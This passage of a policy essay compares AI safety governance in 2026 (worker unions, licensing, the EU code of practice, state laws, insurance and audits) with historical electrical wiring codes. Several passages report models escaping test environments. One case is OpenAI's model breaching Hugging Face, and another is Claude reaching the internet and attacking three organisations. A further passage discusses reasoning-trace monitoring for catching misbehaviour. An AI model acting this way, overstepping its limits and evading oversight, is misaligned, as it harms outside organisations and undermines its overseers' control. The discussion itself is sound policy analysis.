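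Many of these workers test software for a living, but the published terms cover AI that the employer uses at work, not how Microsoft evaluates or releases models. The terms also include no test for "reliable and safe", so a worker who complained would have to argue about what the words mean.

At Google, American staff can join the Alphabet Workers Union, a CWA affiliate that began in 2021 without the formal recognition that would oblige the company to negotiate. The stronger attempt is in London, where members of Britain's Communication Workers Union at Google DeepMind voted by 98 per cent in May 2026 to seek recognition (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Staff outside the union did not vote.

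The workers wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also wanted an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. One researcher hoped for a seat in deployment reviews. That would give staff a part in deciding whether to release a model, a bigger role than wiremen had at the 1896 conference.

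Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). According to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), the Communication Workers Union and another union, Unite, applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot. Reports of how many people the ballot would cover range from 1,000 to 1,200.

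Winning recognition might not give the unions a say over safety rules. Compulsory recognition in Britain covers pay, hours and holidays, and bargaining on anything else needs the employer's agreement. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* lists only those three subjects, and DeepMind's managers have taken the same position, according to Steinhorn's sources. The researchers' best argument for bargaining over more than that is that Google would find them hard to replace.

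### Staff who speak together

AI engineers do not have the shared training or entry rules of a trade, but thousands of them know one another's work and sometimes act together. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Of the 1,134 signatures in akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 were anonymous.

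The statement's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement therefore looks more like the 1896 conference, where engineers and managers met, than like a union demand. But its signatories did not commit themselves to any rule, whereas the 1896 delegates produced a text that a wireman could follow on the job.

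Staff have had less success when they opposed their employers. Early in 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter against loosening limits on military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Google signed a Pentagon contract for "any lawful purpose" that spring, over the objections of more than 600 of its staff. In 2018, by contrast, several resignations and a petition signed by thousands led Google to abandon a military contract. Current and former employees told Fortune that layoffs and spending on AI had since weakened their position.

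Some employees left Google DeepMind. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes lobbying senior managers against the deal and drawing up a framework that was never evaluated. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over military contracts. She also published her employment contract, which barred staff from ever disparaging DeepMind. Steinhorn reports that the company now plans to amend such clauses. An engineer bound by one would take a legal risk by telling the public that the company had ignored its own safety rules.

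The three researchers OpenAI fired had been doing something closer to writing a safety code. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. This works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, a property researchers call monitorability. Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to preserve it. If the companies had agreed, they would have had a common rule drafted by practitioners.

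Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that OpenAI says it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information, while they say it punished them for being outspoken about safety. They deny sharing confidential information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right from the public accounts. Even if OpenAI was right, its staff need written rules on how they may work with outside safety organisations, as Korbak and colleagues point out. They also asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September 2026 promise to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's.

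Twenty House Democrats, citing The New York Times, said that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, OpenAI's engineers had identified the missing safeguard before the accident but had no authority to require it.

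### Certificates and licences

In the United States and Britain, nobody needs a licence to train, test or release an AI model. Most American electricians must pass an exam on the code before they can work for pay, but an engineer who judges a model safe needs only the employer's confidence. Governments have acted against particular models. In 2026, for example, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, but those controls had nothing to do with the qualifications of the people who built the models.

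Private organizations certify some AI skills. ISACA, an association of information-technology auditors, offers the Advanced in AI Audit certificate to people who already hold an auditing qualification. The exam covers governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and audit techniques. Google Cloud's Professional Machine Learning Engineer exam tests whether a candidate can build and run models with Google's tools. A candidate can pass either exam without having tested an advanced model for dangerous abilities.

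At the 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said there was no clear framework for deciding which evaluators to trust, and in which areas. Deb Raji, a researcher who has worked as an auditor, said that audits and certification had little standardisation and that auditors had no protection against retaliation.

Licensing would address some of this. Customers cannot judge a model's safety any better than a householder can judge hidden wiring. A licence would also help an engineer under pressure to sign off an unfinished test, who could refuse on the grounds that they would lose their licence. Replacing that engineer would gain the employer little if every qualified replacement was under the same rule. Basic competence is also worth enforcing. Lauren McIlvenny, a security specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the workshop that ordinary secure development practices would have prevented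 about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems.

There are three arguments against licensing AI engineers. Electricians study a settled code, but AI testers still disagree about methods, and an exam written this year could be out of date by next summer. Licensing would also shrink a small pool of evaluators, which would benefit people already in the field, as local licensing seems to have benefited electricians. Finally, executives decide when to release a model, and an exam for engineers would not bind them.

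A licence for everyone who writes AI code would therefore be hard to justify now. A narrower rule looks more workable. It would require a qualified person, independent of the product team, to sign the evaluation of any model above a set level of ability. It would have the same weakness that members of Parliament saw in Britain's Part P, which let a qualified supervisor take responsibility for other people's work.

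### When AI agents do the engineering

All these routes depend on people doing the work. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing the large majority of the code the company merged into its own software, according to Nolan's report on the Pacing statement. A safety code that relies on trained workers then has fewer people to apply it.

The remaining engineers mostly review. An engineer who once wrote ten changes a day might now approve 100 written by agents, which leaves less than five minutes for each in an eight-hour day, even with no other work. The electricians' union addressed a version of this problem by limiting the number of apprentices under each journeyman, and a code for AI engineering could similarly cap how many changes one person may approve.

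Automation could also make some rules easier to enforce. A company can program its systems to reject any training run without a monitor attached, and fatigue and deadline pressure don't affect an automated check. But someone has to write the check, and a manager can order its removal. Agents could follow written rules more consistently than people do, though OpenAI's tests of Sol after the Hugging Face breach give reason to doubt this.

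DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union before the company can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable. Liguori argues that staff still have leverage because systems like Gemini need constant maintenance. That is probably true for now, but their leverage will shrink as agents take over the maintenance. A right to refuse a project gives engineers little power if an agent can quickly finish it instead.

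## What binds AI codes today

A company can ignore a written rule about testing or releasing AI models without consequence unless an outsider can penalize it. Insurers, power companies, inspectors, lenders and courts penalized violations of the wiring codes. The table shows who, as of early December 2026, could penalize an AI company for breaking such a rule.

| Force | Who can impose a cost | Has it happened? | What is missing |
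|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The European Commission, California's attorney general and, from January 2027, New York's | The Commission has requested information; no known fines | Routine inspection |
| Insurance | Insurers that exclude AI risks or charge more for them | Some insurers can now exclude AI | Loss records, and a reason why developers must buy cover |
| Listing | Certifiers and outside auditors | Some AI products have certificates | An agreed test and accredited testers |
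| Money and access | Governments and large customers | The US government has limited who could use some models | A published rule |
| Courts | People harmed by AI | Lawsuits, but apparently no judgment that rests on a safety code | Agreement on what reasonable care requires |

### A European code that earns legal credit

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Act describes these duties broadly, and a separate code of practice sets out ways to meet them. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics, safety specialists, copyright holders and campaign groups, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Developers could comment but did not control the text, which was much the same position equipment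 makers were in after the 1896 wiring conference.

The code appeared on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. It asks them to write a safety framework, assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, with less paperwork than other methods require. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The code works much like the "deemed-to-satisfy" rule for wiring in Britain's old supply regulations.

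Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign. The European Commission's list of signatories later had 28 names and now has 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The eight that left, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, seem to be small firms that probably had no advanced model for the code to cover. Meta declined to sign. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, is on the list. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, which suggests the administration thought the code had some force.

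Lawmakers expected detailed technical standards to support the Act, as product standards support the National Electrical Code. CEN and CENELEC, the bodies that write many European standards, missed their original 2025 deadline for these standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, partly because the standards were not ready. For general-purpose models, the code of practice serves in place of a European standard until one exists.

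### Fines and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to examine models, restrict their sale and fine their suppliers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Models already on the market when the rules began have until 2027 to comply, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

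The Commission may soon use these powers. In the summer of 2026, besides OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during testing. In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

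The Act exempts research, and both breaches happened while the companies were testing models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption covers everything a company does before release, the Act does not govern the stage where the most serious known accidents have occurred. Both companies signed the code, so a case against either would be the first real test of whether a signature reduces a penalty.

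### State laws that hold companies to their own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework.

The law therefore gives legal force to whatever the company wrote, as if a town had ordered each electrical contractor to write its own wiring rules and then fined those that broke them. An unmonitored training run that uses tools could break California law if the company's framework promises to monitor all such runs, but not if it promises only to consider monitoring. This gives cautious companies a reason to make their promises vaguer. Companies can also change their frameworks but must publish major changes, with reasons, within 30 days,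 so OpenAI's promise to do this repeats a legal duty.

According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, the law does require a framework to cover certain topics, including alignment with national and international standards, independent assessments, security for unreleased models and a plan for responding to incidents. Developers must review the framework every year and publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

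Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Instead of publishing their risk assessments of models they use internally, developers now send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It is debatable whether the final law covers the Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody.

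*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must wait for press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but its description is fair. Electrical inspectors, by contrast, visit buildings even when no one has complained.

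*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), defends California's law as a way to gather evidence. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early or act too late if they wait, so California lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose the results. The report also concedes that the state needs better evaluators and fuller incident reports. One of its authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The state's first annual summary of incidents is due from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and should help show how much evidence the law produces.

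New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. Large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, according to Davis Polk (2026). Unlike California, New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department already regulates insurers. The Bureau of Standards recommended the same method for its power-line code in 1918. Illinois has a framework similar to California's.

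New York also cut its maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company's first violation can now cost it up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The table compares the maximum fines for a hypothetical company with revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $38,000 a minute.

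| Law | Maximum fine | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 11 days |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 79 minutes |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| California, each violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |

One state fine would hardly affect the company's decisions, but a prosecutor could allege many violations at once, and the bad publicity might cost the company more than the penalty. No state appears to have fined anyone under these laws yet.

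### Federal control without a published rule

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Participation was voluntary, and the order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

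Officials seem to have gone further in practice. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, cites two unnamed people who said the administration was deciding which companies and public bodies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen early users themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

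This is the closest AI counterpart to a power company's refusal to connect a building, since a developer cannot earn much from a model that customers are not allowed to use. Electricians could buy the wiring code, but the White House did not publish the testing framework it finalised in August 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a de facto licensing system and noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. Engineers cannot follow a secret rule, and if officials hold back a model, its developer cannot easily show that they applied the rule unfairly.

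Members of Congress have proposed replacing this with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI newsletter Transformer, compares three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
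|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Main control | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Government must approve each advanced model before release | Models must meet government safety standards before release |

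The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. OpenAI released Astra in early September 2026 and had shelved its planned successor by the end of the month, so 18 months could cover many generations of models.

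None of the bills is law. The original FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), but Obernolte has not joined the revised version. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

### Insurance policies and a standard for agents

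Fire insurers could demand good wiring because owners wanted fire cover. Some liability insurers have instead excluded AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. Businesses with these exclusions must pay for their own AI accidents, which may make them more careful, but the exclusions don't specify how to test a model.

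Other insurers are adding cover. Recamara (2026) reports in *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* that the insurer began explicitly covering AI in its intellectual property policy in September 2026. That would help a business accused of copying someone's work, but not one whose AI agent deleted a customer's files.

The nearest equivalent to the 1897 code and its insurers is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company has raised $40 million and that insurance backs the standard. An underwriter sets the premium according to risks such as users tricking the agent, false answers and data leaks. In August 2026 Lovable became the first coding-agent platform to earn the certificate, which comes with underwriting at Lloyd's of London, according to *Lovable gets AI agent certification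 backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October the accountants' professional body, the AICPA, joined the start-up in offering a certification that reviews the business risks of AI systems.

Uptake is still early. Coding agents are among the most widely used kinds of agent, yet no platform offering them had this certificate until August. The standard covers agents that businesses deploy, so a laboratory could let an unreleased model break into another company without putting any customer's certificate at risk.

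### Certificates and hired auditors

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and accredited firms can certify that an organisation meets them. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. An auditor checks, for example, that the company has assigned responsibility for risks and reviews them regularly. The certificate is evidence of orderly management, but it does not include test results for any particular model. Underwriters Laboratories also inspected factories, but only after testing the product itself, such as a socket.

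Outside auditors may soon look more closely at the leading developers. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

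Under the timetable, the auditor arrives at least a month before the standards it will check are due. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Still, hiring auditors is more than most of the companies' own frameworks require, and an auditor who resigned in protest would embarrass the company.

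There is little agreement on how such an auditor should work. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, draws on interviews with people who do this work. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, said she has to help each client define what a good result would be. Shea Brown, who runs an audit firm, said that clients cannot tell which auditors are competent, and would create an accreditation system first. Fathom also found no shared rules on conflicts of interest, although many evaluators do other business with the companies they might test. Wiring inspectors in 1897 already had a published table to inspect against, whereas these auditors often have to set the criteria with the customer.

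### Could insurers and laboratories do it again?

Some people want insurers and private testers to do for AI what they did for wiring. Neely argues that insurers can discipline companies faster than governments can, because an insurance contract states how far the insurer trusts a company through its premium and exclusions. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have reason to check the work honestly. They can revise their terms every year without a vote in Congress, and apply the same terms to careful and careless companies. Having the same terms for everyone matters most, since Anthropic's main reason for loosening its own commitments was that its rivals might not be bound by the same rules.

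Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also argues for private testers in comments published by Capitol Releases. He says that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology, and that competing verifiers accountable for real-world results would do better. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills both rely on such organisations.

The plan depends on conditions that fire insurers had and AI insurers mostly lack, such as a record of losses. Fire insurers had data on the early electrical fires in New England's mills, but nobody has a comparable record for serious accidents involving advanced AI models. Suppose such an accident would cost $10 billion. If the chance of one in a given year is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 million, and if it is 1 in 20, the expected loss is $500 million. An insurer that cannot tell which figure is closer will either charge far too much or refuse cover.

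Insurers can also refuse to cover AI more easily than they could refuse to cover wiring. A fire policy that excluded wiring fires would have left a mill owner exposed to one of the main hazards, so an insurer could not sensibly sell one, but a liability policy that excludes AI is still useful. The developer can then go without AI cover, because the state laws don't require it and a rich company can pay ordinary claims itself. In the worst accidents, claims might exceed what the company could pay, even with insurance, so neither its own losses nor its insurer's would match the harm to everyone else.

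Insurers also try to prevent the losses they pay for. The 1897 code covered fire far more thoroughly than shock. Insurers of AI agents would have good reason to prevent leaks of a client's data, and much less reason to prevent harms that are hard to trace to one product, such as a model helping someone plan an attack.

Competition among testers could weaken testing as well as improve it, because a developer who pays the tester may prefer the one most likely to pass its model. Underwriters Laboratories faced the same temptation to be lenient, but insurers used its ratings and would have lost money on lax ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal testing regime, observes that with roughly five leading laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry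 built from scratch. It adds that a government requirement would bind developers only to the extent that the testing agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

Insurance therefore seems a more promising way to make safety codes binding for ordinary business products than for the most advanced models. Thousands of companies sell agents that handle refunds or write code, their failures are frequent enough to count, and customers can ask for a certificate before buying. But only a few companies train the leading models, and the losses that worry people most have not happened yet.

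### Buyers, lenders and suppliers of computing

The Rural Electrification Administration bound rural power lines to a safety code by putting safety conditions in its loan contracts. AI companies raise most of their money from private investors, who may care about safety but have no code to attach to an investment. A cloud company could in principle refuse computing power to a developer that skipped its safety tests, as a utility refuses electricity to an uninspected house. But Amazon and Google both rent computing power to Anthropic and have invested in it, so cutting it off would hurt their own investment.

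Governments can also set conditions when they buy. An executive order of July 2025 told US agencies to include terms in their contracts for language models requiring the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke those terms, the supplier has to pay the cost of removing the model. The rule therefore carries a penalty, but it concerns political bias and accuracy rather than safety testing. An agency could enforce a testing code the same way by refusing to buy any model whose developer had not published, say, a confidence interval with each safety score. But a company could decline the sale, as most private power companies declined the government's farm loans.

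Private buyers are starting to set their own conditions. Lovable sought its certificate partly to satisfy corporate purchasing departments, which ask suppliers for proof of security before signing. Fathom reports that companies using AI mostly build their own checks, so a supplier may have to answer different questions for every customer. British wiring contractors had a similar problem when insurers and supply companies each had their own rules. People who use a chatbot at home, however, accept whatever terms the company offers.

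### What lawyers can do with a framework

Injured people can use a company's own rules against it in court. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their amended complaint alleges that, before his death, the company weakened its written rules for how ChatGPT should handle conversations about suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. The complaint uses the company's rules as evidence of what a careful company would have done, much as a lawyer might use the NEC in a town that never adopted it.

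A frontier safety framework could serve the same purpose. Suppose a company promises in its framework to monitor all tests that use hacking tools, and a model breaks into a hospital during an unmonitored test. The hospital's lawyer would quote the promise to the jury. A company that kept its promise would quote it in its defense, but the jury could still decide that the whole industry was too slow to take a sensible precaution, as the court did with the tugs that had no radios.

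Fathom points out that the law has mostly not settled whether the developer, the business using the model or the evaluator is responsible when a system passes an independent test and later does harm. That uncertainty discourages people from becoming evaluators, because they could face a claim far larger than their fee. Chowdhury wants legal protection for them, and Brown wants specialised insurance. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harm as what would give the other obligations consequences, but warns that a general principle of liability is not yet a standard courts can apply.

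### A lawsuit over slowing down

Antitrust law could discourage companies from writing a common code. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

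The subscribers have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements are usually weak evidence of one. Lawyers may still advise AI companies to avoid each other, since the Supreme Court ruled against the steel companies in the plastic conduit case. But the steel companies had packed a meeting to keep out a competitor's product. A safety rule that came out of a fair procedure and applied to everyone would be much easier to defend.

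What the companies agree on would also matter. If five developers promised to publish a confidence interval with every safety score, customers would lose nothing and would learn more. If the five promised not to release any model above a certain hacking score before next summer, they would be jointly keeping a product off the market. They might have an excellent reason, but such an agreement would be close to what the subscribers allege.

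In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could identify subjects that companies can safely discuss, without protecting cartels. It would not settle the harder question of whether companies could agree to delay a dangerous model. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could set such a limit itself, and companies would have to obey it without needing to agree among themselves.
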